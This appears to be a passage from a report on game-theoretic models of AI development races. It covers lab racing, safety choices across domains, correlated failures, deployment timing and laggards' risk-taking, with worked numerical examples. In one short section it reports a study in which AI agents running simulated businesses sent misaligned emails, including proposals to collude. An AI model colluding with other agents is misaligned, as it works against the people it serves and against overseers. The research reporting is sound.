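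The dangerous period of development lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule. Under the rule, the chance of catastrophe is 6%, or about 4% if every lab also puts a quarter of its computing power into safety. The labs go faster than the rule would allow both because each wants to win the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, since the other two labs bear the rest.

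Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept it. On the paper's scale, a 75% chance of catastrophe is a total hazard of about 1.39. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 justifies another month of delay, but a racing lab requires about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the hazard to other labs, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

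The contest's effect on the probability of catastrophe depends on which force Gan removes first:

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but labs still count a third of their hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest remains, but labs count all of their hazard | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

If the contest is removed first, the period lengthens from 18 to 55 months and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks by 63 of its 69 percentage points, or 91%. If the labs already count all of their own hazard, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two figures average 65%. They differ so much because the forces reinforce each other. When a lab ignores most of the harm it causes, a prize only a third as attractive justifies the same speed.

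Competition for the prize explains less of the racing if the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing this competition first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, an average of 44%. The claim that competition explains most of the racing therefore depends on a high estimate of the danger and on the order of removal.

In this model, if the prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's value and nothing else changes, the period lengthens to about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. Halving the advantage of an early arrival has the same effect, because a lab's choice of speed depends only on the product of the prize and the advantage. Doubling the advantage instead pushes the labs to the maximum possible research share, which shortens the period to under 15 months and raises the probability of catastrophe to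 81%.

These figures come from the baseline scenario's assumptions, including the size of the prize, not from measurements of real labs. If the contest is weaker in the real world, then either labs race less than the scenario assumes or something else drives them.

Gan's model also measures capability on a single index and gives the whole prize for leadership to one lab. If different labs won the markets for chatbots, coding and robotics, each would gain less from being first overall, which would slow the race in this model. But a separate contest for each market could restore much of the pressure to race, as the three-battle example shows for a proportional prize.

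## Safety choices when each rival leads in one domain

Models of divided prizes predict how hard rivals compete, but not how careful they are. Studying safety in this case requires adding a second domain to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The two-domain version below is unpublished and illustrative, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates.

### The leader's safety is its lead divided by the split loss

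Rival 1 leads by 0.4 in domain A, and rival 2 leads by 0.3 in domain B. Each domain works like the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a rival's score is its capability minus its safety level. All capabilities are public. Each rival now chooses a separate safety level for each domain, and disasters in the two domains are independent.

If a disaster occurs in either domain, both rivals get 0. Otherwise, a rival gets 1 for winning both domains and 1 − m if each rival wins one. A rival that loses both gets 0 because enmity e is 1.

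Suppose that rival 1 wins A with safety s₁ and rival 2 wins B with safety s₂. Both domains are safe with probability s₁s₂, so each rival expects s₁s₂(1 − m). Rival 2 could try to win A as well, but to overcome a lead of 0.4 it would need a safety level there of just under s₁ − 0.4. The attempt pays only if

(s₁ − 0.4)s₂ > s₁s₂(1 − m).

The safety of domain B, s₂, cancels out, which leaves s₁ > 0.4/m. Rival 1 can therefore take precautions up to 0.4/m without provoking a challenge. By the same argument, rival 2 can take precautions up to 0.3/m in B. In general, the leader's safety in each domain is its lead divided by m, capped at 1.

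The divisor is m instead of e because the challenger already has a domain of its own and stands to gain only m.

| Split loss, m | Rival 1's safety in A | Rival 2's safety in B | Total risk of disaster | Each rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 81% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 52% | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.70 |

At m = 0.5, taking A would double rival 2's prize from 0.5 to 1 but halve the chance of avoiding a disaster in A from 0.8 to 0.4, so rival 2 gains nothing by trying. If rival 1 took any more precautions, the attempt would become worthwhile. The risk disappears once the split loss is no larger than the smaller of the two leads.

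### Merged races and aligned leads

Adding the two domains together would give rival 1 a net lead of 0.1. In a single race with e = 1, its safety would be 0.1 and the risk of disaster would be 90%. The two-domain version gives a lower risk at every value of m, but only slightly lower (88%) when m = 1 and a split is as bad as total defeat.

Suppose that rival 1 has both leads, 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. In a merged race, this would be a net lead of 0.7, and the risk would be only 30%. With two domains and m = 0.5, the risk is 88%. Rival 2 gets nothing unless it wins a domain, so it will contend for A at any safety level above zero. Rival 1 can keep A only by reducing its safety there to 0.4, and B only by reducing it to 0.3, so both domains are safe only 12% of the time.

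When each rival led in a different domain, with leads of the same size, the risk was 52%. The difference arises because a rival that leads in neither domain has no lead to protect. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since participants who lagged chose unsafe development more often.

This comparison depends on high enmity. If total defeat is worth 1 − e, a rival with no domain challenges in A only if

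(s₁ − 0.4)(1 − m) > s₁(1 − e).

At e = 0.75 and m = 0.5, rival 1 can keep its safety at 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so aligned leads carry the same 52% risk as opposed leads. If enmity falls below 0.75 while m stays at 0.5, aligned leads become safer than opposed ones. A rival that can accept defeat has little reason to take risks to win one domain, but a rival that dislikes a split may still take risks to win a second domain.

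Opposed leads are safer when (1 − m)² > 1 − e. This condition always holds if a split leaves each rival exactly halfway between victory and defeat, because m then equals e/2. Opposed leads are more dangerous only when a split is nearly as bad as defeat and defeat is tolerable.

### Which domains are dangerous

If only A, perhaps frontier models, can cause a shared disaster, precautions in B serve no purpose in the model. Both rivals therefore drop them, and rival 2 wins B because it leads there. At m = 0.5, rival 1's safety in A is still 0.8, and the total risk falls from 52% to 20%. If only B is dangerous, the risk is 40%.

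A race for A alone, with the same lead and e = 1, would have a 60% risk of disaster. The follower's lead in a harmless domain cuts that risk by two-thirds, because in a disaster the follower would also lose the prize in that domain. This result requires the follower to value the harmless domain highly.

Adding domains can add hazards, but it also makes each domain a smaller share of the prize. Suppose the prize is proportional to the number of domains won and every lead is 0.3. With two domains, a successful challenger goes from half the prize to all of it, and each leader's safety is 0.6. With four domains, two led by each rival, a successful challenger goes only from half the prize to three-quarters, and each leader's safety is 0.9. If every domain is dangerous, the total risk is 64% with two domains and 34% with four. With leads of only 0.1, however, the total risk is 96% with two domains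 and 99% with four.

Gan finds a similar tension when adding labs rather than domains. If each lab's frontier brings its own fixed hazard, labs may put less computing power into capability research as their number grows. But in the calibrated cases of one to five labs, total risk still rises with each added lab.

### When safety choices are linked

The extension lets a rival be careless in one domain and careful in the other, which real developers may not be able to do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The effect appears only in some models, but in those, a shortcut in cyber work could make the same developer's robots less safe. A shared budget also links the two domains. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat speed and safety as uses of the same scarce resources, and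 a developer working in two domains would have to split those resources among more uses.

Suppose that m = 0.5, that each rival must use one safety level for everything it builds, and that its two projects fail independently. If both rivals start at full safety, each expects a payoff of 0.5 from a safe split. To win A, rival 2 would have to reduce its safety to just under 0.6 in both domains, and would avoid disaster only 36% of the time. To win B, rival 1 would have to reduce its safety to just under 0.7, and would avoid disaster 49% of the time. Both would do worse than with the safe split, so full safety is an equilibrium and the risk of disaster is zero instead of 52%.

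That result reverses if each rival runs both domains on one system, where a single flaw would ruin both. Rival 2 could then win both domains with a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, and rival 1 could do so with a 70% chance. Both figures are better than the 0.5 each gets from a split. Whether linked safety choices help therefore depends on whether faults in the two domains occur separately or together.

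Dependence also matters when the safety choices are separate. Suppose the same underlying difficulty decides the outcome in both domains, so that the more careful project fails only when the less careful one does too. With m = 0.5, rival 1 can now sustain a safety level of only 0.7 in A, while rival 2's safety in B remains 0.6. Rival 1 is less careful than before, yet the total risk falls from 52% to 40% because the disasters overlap.

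### Other limits of the two-domain model

The two rivals may not dislike a split equally, and each leader's safety depends on the other side's split loss, m. If m is 0.8 for rival 2 and 0.3 for rival 1, then rival 1 can choose a safety level of only 0.5 in A, while rival 2 can be fully careful in B. The risk is 50%, all of it from A. Making a split more acceptable to rival 2 would therefore let rival 1 be more careful in A.

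The model also assumes that the higher score always wins. Roussel and colleagues instead apply the logistic formula to the lead divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. If that measure is 0.2 and precautions are equal, the lead of 0.4 would hold 88% of the time and the lead of 0.3 would hold 82%. One rival would then win both domains in about a quarter of races. Because total defeat would be possible even with opposed leads, enmity would affect safety again.

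There are also several equilibria, and the table gives the safest one. A follower that loses a domain anyway gets the same payoff from a range of safety levels. If it chose a very low one, the leader would have to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. At m = 0.5, if the followers took no precautions, the leaders' safety levels would fall to 0.4 and 0.3 and the risk would rise to 88%. The table and the Δ/e result in the original model both assume that a follower never chooses a safety level at which it would rather lose than win.

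Precautions in the model only slow a rival down. If they also cost money, one rival's carelessness can make the other careless too. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, study threats that can strike only once and whose risk depends on what others do, such as security failures at airlines. In their framework, an agent's incentive to invest in safety depends on how others act, and a change by some agents can tip the rest from one equilibrium to another.

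The same thing can happen with two domains. Suppose m = 0.3, where the table shows no risk, and full precautions in a domain reduce the leader's payoff by 0.4. If the other domain is certain to be safe, precautions raise the leader's expected payoff from 0 to 0.7 before subtracting the 0.4, so the leader does better by taking them. If the other domain is safe only half the time, the gain is 0.35, which is less than 0.4, so the leader does better without them. Both rivals being careful is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both being careless.

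### Why similar technologies encourage early deployment

In the two-domain model, a firm gains safety by giving up speed. Choi and colleagues instead ask when a firm should deploy a technology that may be unsafe. Two identical firms each choose whether to deploy in the first of two periods or to wait and test. Each technology is unsafe with probability λ. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period if its technology is safe, but an unsafe technology causes a catastrophe that costs the firm L. If both firms deploy together, they share the market, and each firm's profit or loss is halved.

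Early deployment reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never gives a false alarm. The disadvantage of waiting is that a rival that deployed early and safely keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

The correlation ρ measures how similar the technologies' safety is. At ρ = 0 their risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

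(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

If testing is perfect (β = 1), early deployment teaches a firm nothing that a test would not. Its only benefit is the larger market share, which matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe. Giving both periods equal weight, the gain is

(chance that both are safe) × (k − ½).

Suppose λ = 0.55, L = 1 and k = 0.74. Deploying alone in the first period yields 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 on average. If both firms deploy, each loses half as much, 0.05. Therefore, if the gain exceeds 0.10, a firm deploys early whatever its rival does. If the gain is between 0.05 and 0.10, it deploys early only if its rival does too.

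| Correlation, ρ | Chance that both are safe | Gain from a larger market share | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.049 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.078 | Both wait, or both deploy |
| 1 | 45% | 0.108 | Both deploy |

Each technology is equally dangerous in every row. When the risks are independent and a firm's technology is safe, its rival's will often have failed, so the firm gets the whole market without having rushed. When the technologies are alike, a firm that succeeds will almost always face a successful rival, so its market share depends on who deployed first.

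At ρ = 1, both firms deploy early and expect 0.175 each, although they would get 0.225 each if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, meaning that both firms deploy early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did. At ρ = 0.5, fear of missing out can produce the same outcome, because each firm deploys only if it expects the other to. With imperfect testing, this fear can cause a race even when the risks are independent.

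### When too few firms deploy

The opposite fault can appear when tests are imperfect, because a rival's deployment then reveals something that a firm's own test might miss. Suppose that the technologies are perfectly correlated, tests catch 80% of unsafe ones, λ = 0.59, L = 1 and k = 0.6. The formulas give these payoffs:

| First period | Payoff to a firm that deploys | Payoff to a firm that waits |
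|---|---|---|
| Both deploy | 0.115 | – |
| Only one deploys | 0.066 | 0.164 |
| Both wait | – | 0.099 |

Both firms would do better if they deployed together than if they both waited. But each prefers to wait while the other takes the risk and reveals whether the shared technology is safe, so neither deploys. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

Insufficient entry can also occur without correlation. If the first-mover advantage is small and the technologies are more likely than not to be unsafe, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave the market, even if the firm would learn nothing from that failure.

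The size of the risk and the first-mover advantage largely determine which fault appears. When L = 1 and both periods count equally, the typical fault changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry as λ rises. When λ is above about 0.73, neither fault occurs, because no firm would deploy early even if the two could coordinate. When λ is below two-thirds, a larger first-mover advantage can turn insufficient entry into a race to the bottom. Greater similarity between the firms generally increases the chance of whichever fault is already likely, but when similarity is high, increasing it further can make insufficient entry less common.

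Too little entry hurts the firms but may benefit everyone else. In the example, if consumers gain as much from a safe technology as a monopolist does, society is better off when both firms wait, provided that it loses more than about 2.2 times one period's monopoly profit in a catastrophe. Most of the disasters in AI race models would be far worse than that.

The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology and that one firm's catastrophe does not destroy its rival's profits. If a disaster ruined everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it or take over the market, so the reasons for waiting apply only to serious but survivable failures. Choi and colleagues also leave out investment in safety, and their firms are identical, so neither firm leads in anything before deployment.

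### Do rival developers share the same flaws?

Rivals can learn even from a less severe failure at one developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that egregious misalignment in any frontier model is evidence about how hard alignment is in general. It asks developers to explain why they do not expect the same problem in their own models.

The formulas by Choi and colleagues show how much such evidence could matter. Suppose that a technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe and passes a test that catches 80% of unsafe ones. If the rival's technology is unrelated, the risk falls to 20%. If the rival's technology then fails, the risk rises to 41% at ρ = 0.5 and to 67% at ρ = 0.8. With L = 1, a firm would deploy at 41% but not at 67%.

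Nobody has measured ρ for catastrophic failures, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) also found that more capable pairs behaved more alike in a simulated trading experiment with seven models. The gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain all of each model's trading. The variance of the unexplained part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging the decisions of any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010.

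The two studies differ on whether a shared developer affects how many mistakes models have in common. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had only 21 pairs of models and could easily have missed one. Both studies imply that the best models may share more mistakes than weaker ones do, even when different companies build them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues on 224 programming problems, in which programs written by different models also failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

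Whether two systems come from different developers is therefore a poor guide to whether they will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a more direct measure on 38 models. They compressed pairs of answers to open-ended questions to estimate how much structure the answers shared, adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of benchmarks, with an average partial correlation of −0.216. Groups of five models chosen for this structural diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help once structural diversity was held constant. The effect is consistent but modest, and the tests cover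 wrong answers, not dangerous actions.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. It counts misaligned emails, such as proposals to collude, that AI agents sent while running simulated businesses. Misalignment rates varied more between versions within a model family (a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points) than between the averages of different families (about 2 points). However, ρ depends on whether the models' failures coincide, and models with similar misalignment rates may still misbehave in different situations.

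The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. It is therefore more reasonable to assume a correlation well above zero between leading language models than to assume independence. The evidence is too indirect to put a number on that correlation.

### Rivals with different technologies

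These studies compare only language models, so they do not show how similar a frontier model is to a rival's robots or chips. Rivals that lead in different domains probably build less similar systems, which would reduce the pressure to deploy first in the model by Choi and colleagues. They may also sell to different customers, so an early start by one would take less business from the other. But the correlation could still be high if the robots run on a language model much like the rival's.

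Using different technologies raises the risk if both rivals deploy anyway and one failure is enough to ruin everyone. With a 55% chance that each technology is unsafe, the chance of at least one failure is 55% if the two are perfectly correlated and 80% if they are independent. In the example with perfect tests, variety still reduces the risk because it leads both firms to wait. Their tests then catch every unsafe technology, whereas firms with identical technologies both deploy and face the 55% risk. Variety is therefore most useful when it leads rivals to wait.

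Sharing technology can also slow a race, even though it makes rivals more alike. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In the model by Choi and colleagues, this corresponds to k falling to one half, which removes the first-mover advantage and with it the effect of correlation on the race to the bottom.

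Partial sharing is riskier. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models to reduce first-mover advantages, but developers who build on the same open model may inherit the same flaws. If a lab publishes late, it keeps some of its head start while its rivals' systems become more like its own. That would increase ρ and leave k above one half, the combination most likely to produce a race to the bottom.

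## Risk-taking by a rival that falls behind in one domain

Researchers disagree about what a rival does when it falls behind. Contest theorists mostly expect it to give up, because its smaller chance of winning no longer justifies the effort. Some researchers who study dangerous technologies expect it to gamble instead, by deploying one it doesn't yet know how to make safe.

### Why a laggard may give up

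In the contest models so far, rivals fight every battle at once. When battles come one after another, each result changes what the next one is worth. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which progress depends on luck as well as effort. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The paper also studies a "two-dimensional" race, but the dimensions are the two rivals' progress, not two areas of capability.

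Economists call a laggard's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. Suppose two equal rivals compete in three domains in turn, the first to win two gets a prize of 1, and the Tullock formula applies with r = 1. Each rival exerts effort of 0.16 in the first domain. In the second, the winner of the first exerts 0.14 and the loser 0.05, so the loser has a 25% chance of drawing level. Winning the first domain therefore raises a rival's chance of overall victory from 50% to 87.5%.

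The rival that is behind holds back in the second battle because winning it only leads to a hard-fought third, which is worth 0.25 to each side after subtracting its effort. The leader has 0.75 at stake, because winning the second battle secures the whole prize of 1, while losing it leads to the third. The rivals' combined effort averages 0.64, compared with 0.75 if they fought all three battles at once.

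Konrad and Kovenock's *Multi-battle contests* (2006, journal version 2009) studies battles in which the rival that makes more effort always wins. If two equal rivals care only about the final prize, the laggard stops trying after a single loss, and the leader wins the remaining battles without effort.

The result changes if each battle also carries a small prize of its own. With a final prize of 1 and a prize of 0.2 for each battle, their formulas give:

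| Position before the battle | Chance that the laggard wins it | Combined spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% for each rival | 1.20 |
| One win behind | 8% | 0.12 |
| Two or more wins behind | 50% | 0.20 |

A rival that is one win behind has only the battle prize of 0.2 at stake, because drawing level leads to another fight that uses up the whole value of the final prize. The leader has 1.2 at stake and nearly always wins. A leader that is two wins ahead would still be ahead after losing one battle, so both sides fight only for the battle prize and have equal chances. Many AI domains probably have their own prizes. A robotics industry earns money even for a country that trails in frontier models, so that country may keep investing in robots even when it is far behind overall.

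Discouragement also depends on how long an early win keeps its value. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a prize's value rivals use up competing for it. In a tug-of-war, where a rival must get a set number of wins ahead to take the prize, total effort stays well below the prize's value however large that number is. Once the gap is wide, the trailing rival gives up long before the finish. The same holds for any series of symmetric contests in which only the number of wins matters, not their order.

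If a rival must win many battles in a row to take the prize, one loss wipes out its lead. The laggard therefore always has a reason to try, and as the required streak grows, total effort approaches the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that effort gets this close to the prize's value only when each side is likely to fall into a weak position at some point before the end. Their example is Nokia, whose lead in older mobile phones lost much of its value when smartphones arrived. By the same reasoning, a laggard in AI should keep investing in domains where a new method could make the leader's advantage obsolete, and give up sooner where the advantage consists of factories and mines.

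People give up less readily than the theory predicts. In the experiment in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), increasing a head start reduced later bids only once the head start was fairly large, and by less than predicted. Participants who had already spent more bid more afterwards, although money already spent should make no difference. This effect was clearer among participants who were behind than among those who were ahead.

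### Why a laggard may gamble

Most of these models assume that the loser misses the prize but suffers no further penalty. Deng and colleagues note Gelder's earlier finding that a laggard facing a severe penalty for losing may compete much harder than the leader. If the laggard can also trade safety for speed, it may compete harder by taking more risk.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states lose 1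 if there is a disaster.

A state at level 1 can deploy only one version, which is at the limit of the state's knowledge. A state at level 2 can achieve the same capability more safely. The simplified case below applies the model's rules to illustrative numbers and assumes that neither state is likely to learn more before the race ends.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each attempt at deployment has a 20% chance of ending the race. For the leader, which uses its safer version, that 20% consists of a 19% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster. For the laggard it consists of 9% and 11%. So if the leader's attempt settles the race, the result is a disaster 5% of the time, and if the laggard's attempt settles it, 55% of the time. The laggard prefers to compete if

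0.55 < 0.05 + 0.95e, which means that e must be above about 0.53.

The left side is the laggard's expected loss when its own attempt settles the race, and the right side is its expected loss when the leader's attempt does. Below the threshold, the laggard stays out and the total risk of disaster is 5%. Above it, each state settles the race half the time and the risk rises to 30%. If the laggard caught up, it could use the safer version too, and the risk would return to 5%. When enmity is high, the risk of disaster is therefore greater with the laggard close behind than with the two states level.

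The laggard must also be capable enough to have a real chance of winning. If each attempt ended the race only 12% of the time and the risks of disaster stayed the same, the laggard would have a 1% chance of victory per attempt and would gamble only if enmity were above 0.91. Stafford and colleagues compare such states to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept defeat, while those slightly closer may cut corners because they have no other way to win.

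At moderate enmity, a race with a clear leader is instead safer than a tie, though the difference is tiny in this example. At very low enmity (0.1 or less here), both states can wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse. The results also hold in versions with three states and in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

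The two predictions about laggards could both be true. In the discouragement models, effort is costly and there is no risk of disaster, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* progress is free and rivals choose only how much risk to take. A real laggard could cut both its research budget and its precautions, since deploying an existing system early may cost much less than building a better one.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

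Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire, because states that would otherwise have waited may be tempted to deploy a safer technology. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If the most capable version a state can build has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys until the laggard catches up or the leader masters the technology. Between 17% and 20%, the leader deploys its safer version and the laggard waits. Below 17%, both deploy the most capable version they can.

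With the example's other values unchanged, the model gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4% when the most capable version has a 21% risk per deployment. If researchers reduce the risk per deployment to 16%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. Even if they reduce it to 5%, the overall chance is about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

When both states are already deploying their most capable versions, any further improvement in safety helps. States are more likely to do this when enmity is high, so safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making less powerful versions safer. This advice is hard to apply because nobody knows where the thresholds lie for a real technology.

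### People in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Its analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards.

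Unsafe development also earned more in each round. A safe player earned 1 if the other player was safe and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 or 2 in the same two cases. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

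The results supported neither hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after seeing these results.

That analysis gives modest support for the idea that players take more risks when they are behind. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) without controlling for each player's first choice.

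The effect also depended on what the player had just done. Players who had been unsafe in the previous round when the other had not were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe if they were ahead. The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. Seeing the other player choose unsafe development nearly doubled the odds of doing the same, which suggests people were matching their rivals at least as much as trying to catch up.

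The rules gave players who had fallen behind a further reason to choose the unsafe option. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play unsafe in every round and collect the higher payment at no risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about risks that fall on one company than about shared hazards, which would hurt the loser too.

### Language models in the same race

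*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with a human average of 56%. Individual people varied widely, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe decisions 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of position. Players reach the lead partly by making unsafe decisions, so these differences don't isolate the effect of position.

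A model may also fail to detect that it is behind. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Small changes in how the game was presented also altered its choices. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models to predict what companies or governments would do, and they are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

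### Behind in one domain and ahead in another

Both experiments had only one race, so a player who fell behind had nowhere else to compete. A rival that leads in another domain can retreat to that domain, take risks in the one where it is behind, or use its lead to catch up. The calculations that follow are small extensions of the published models, and nobody has tested them on people.

Retreat makes most sense when the split loss, m, is low. Suppose two equally efficient rivals compete for domain A and then for domain B, and losing both is worth 0. After A is settled, the loser can still gain 1 − m by winning B, while the winner can gain only m. Under the Tullock formula with r = 1, each rival's chance of winning B is proportional to what it has at stake. The loser of A therefore wins B 80% of the time at m = 0.2, but only 20% of the time at m = 0.8, because one domain is then worth little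 without the other and the discouragement effect returns.

Stafford and colleagues expect most states to turn to other technologies or other sources of strength before making unsustainable sacrifices to stay in one race. A leader could also make leaving the race more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

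Access to a rival's work can matter as much as the difference in strengths. *Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race* (Fershtman and Markovich, 2009) models two firms that must complete six stages to finish an invention. One firm has lower costs in the first three stages and the other in the last three. If neither can copy the other, both have to invest in their weak stages too. When work in a weak stage costs twice as much, the firm with the early advantage wins 54% of the time, even though both firms face the same total difficulty, because its early progress gives it a reason to invest more.

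If each firm can copy the other's results for free and their abilities differ enough, each works only on the stages where it is strong. In one example, total investment falls from 156 to 45, and the average time to completion rises from 13 quarters to 31. Part of the slowdown occurs because the firms share the market, which makes the invention less profitable for each. The stages all belong to one invention, so the model shows when rivals divide up the work but not who leads in separate domains. Still, it suggests that a state will more readily neglect its weak domain if it can copy or buy what its rival develops there.

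A laggard is drawn to gamble in its weak domain when it would lose too much by retreating. If the laggard in the simplified case above also has a secure and safe lead in a second domain, it loses m instead of e when the leader wins the first. In a disaster it still loses everything, including the domain it already holds. It therefore gambles only if m is above 0.53, however high enmity is. The same restraint appeared in the two-domain safety model, where each rival had a lead to protect.

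The restraint can fail when the conversion rate out of the weak domain is high, because the lead in the other domain is then not secure. Suppose a state leads in robotics but expects its rival's frontier models to produce better robots within a few years. If it lost the race in models, it would lose both domains. Its loss would again be e, and it would have the same reason to gamble as a rival with no lead.

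A high conversion rate into the weak domain, by contrast, discourages the laggard from gambling, because it can wait to catch up. In the earlier catch-up example, closing the gap took three years at γ = 0.25. Suppose each state can make one attempt a year, with the same odds as before, and the laggard can use the safer version once it has caught up. It would gamble in the first year only if m were above 0.74, and in the last year before catching up only if m were above 0.95. At γ = 0.05, catching up would take 15 years, by which time the leader would almost certainly have finished. The first-year threshold would be 0.54, nearly the same as for a rival that could never catch up.

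## When a rival deploys or strikes first

A state that expects to lose ground by waiting can preempt its rival by deploying its own technology first, or by disabling the rival's project through sabotage, a cyberattack or military force. Fear of disaster may do nothing to slow deployment if the disaster would hit both sides whoever deployed, but fear of retaliation gives a state a good reason not to attack.

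### Why the cost of a disaster can drop out

The theory of investment under uncertainty usually recommends waiting before a costly and irreversible step. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development anyway. In the model, two identical states can each deploy AGI at any moment. Its value, V, varies unpredictably over time. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the states spend on safety research. If deployment is safe, the state that went first (the leader) gets the prize, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

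leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Tan sets S close to zero, assuming the first state with AGI would dominate the other in every field. A state would then rather lead than follow if V is above I/π. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect when the states deploy.

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 50. Each state is willing to deploy first once V reaches 12.5. At that point the leader expects 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, and the follower also expects −10. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but a state that holds back while its rival deploys still bears the risk.

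The leader's own expected payoff becomes positive only when V is above 25. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 25 the suicide region, because states deploy there although they expect to lose by it. A planner who cared about both states would wait until V reached 37.5. A costlier disaster widens these gaps without delaying the race:

| Cost of disaster to each state, D | Value at which states deploy | Value at which the leader gains | Value at which the two states gain jointly |
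|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

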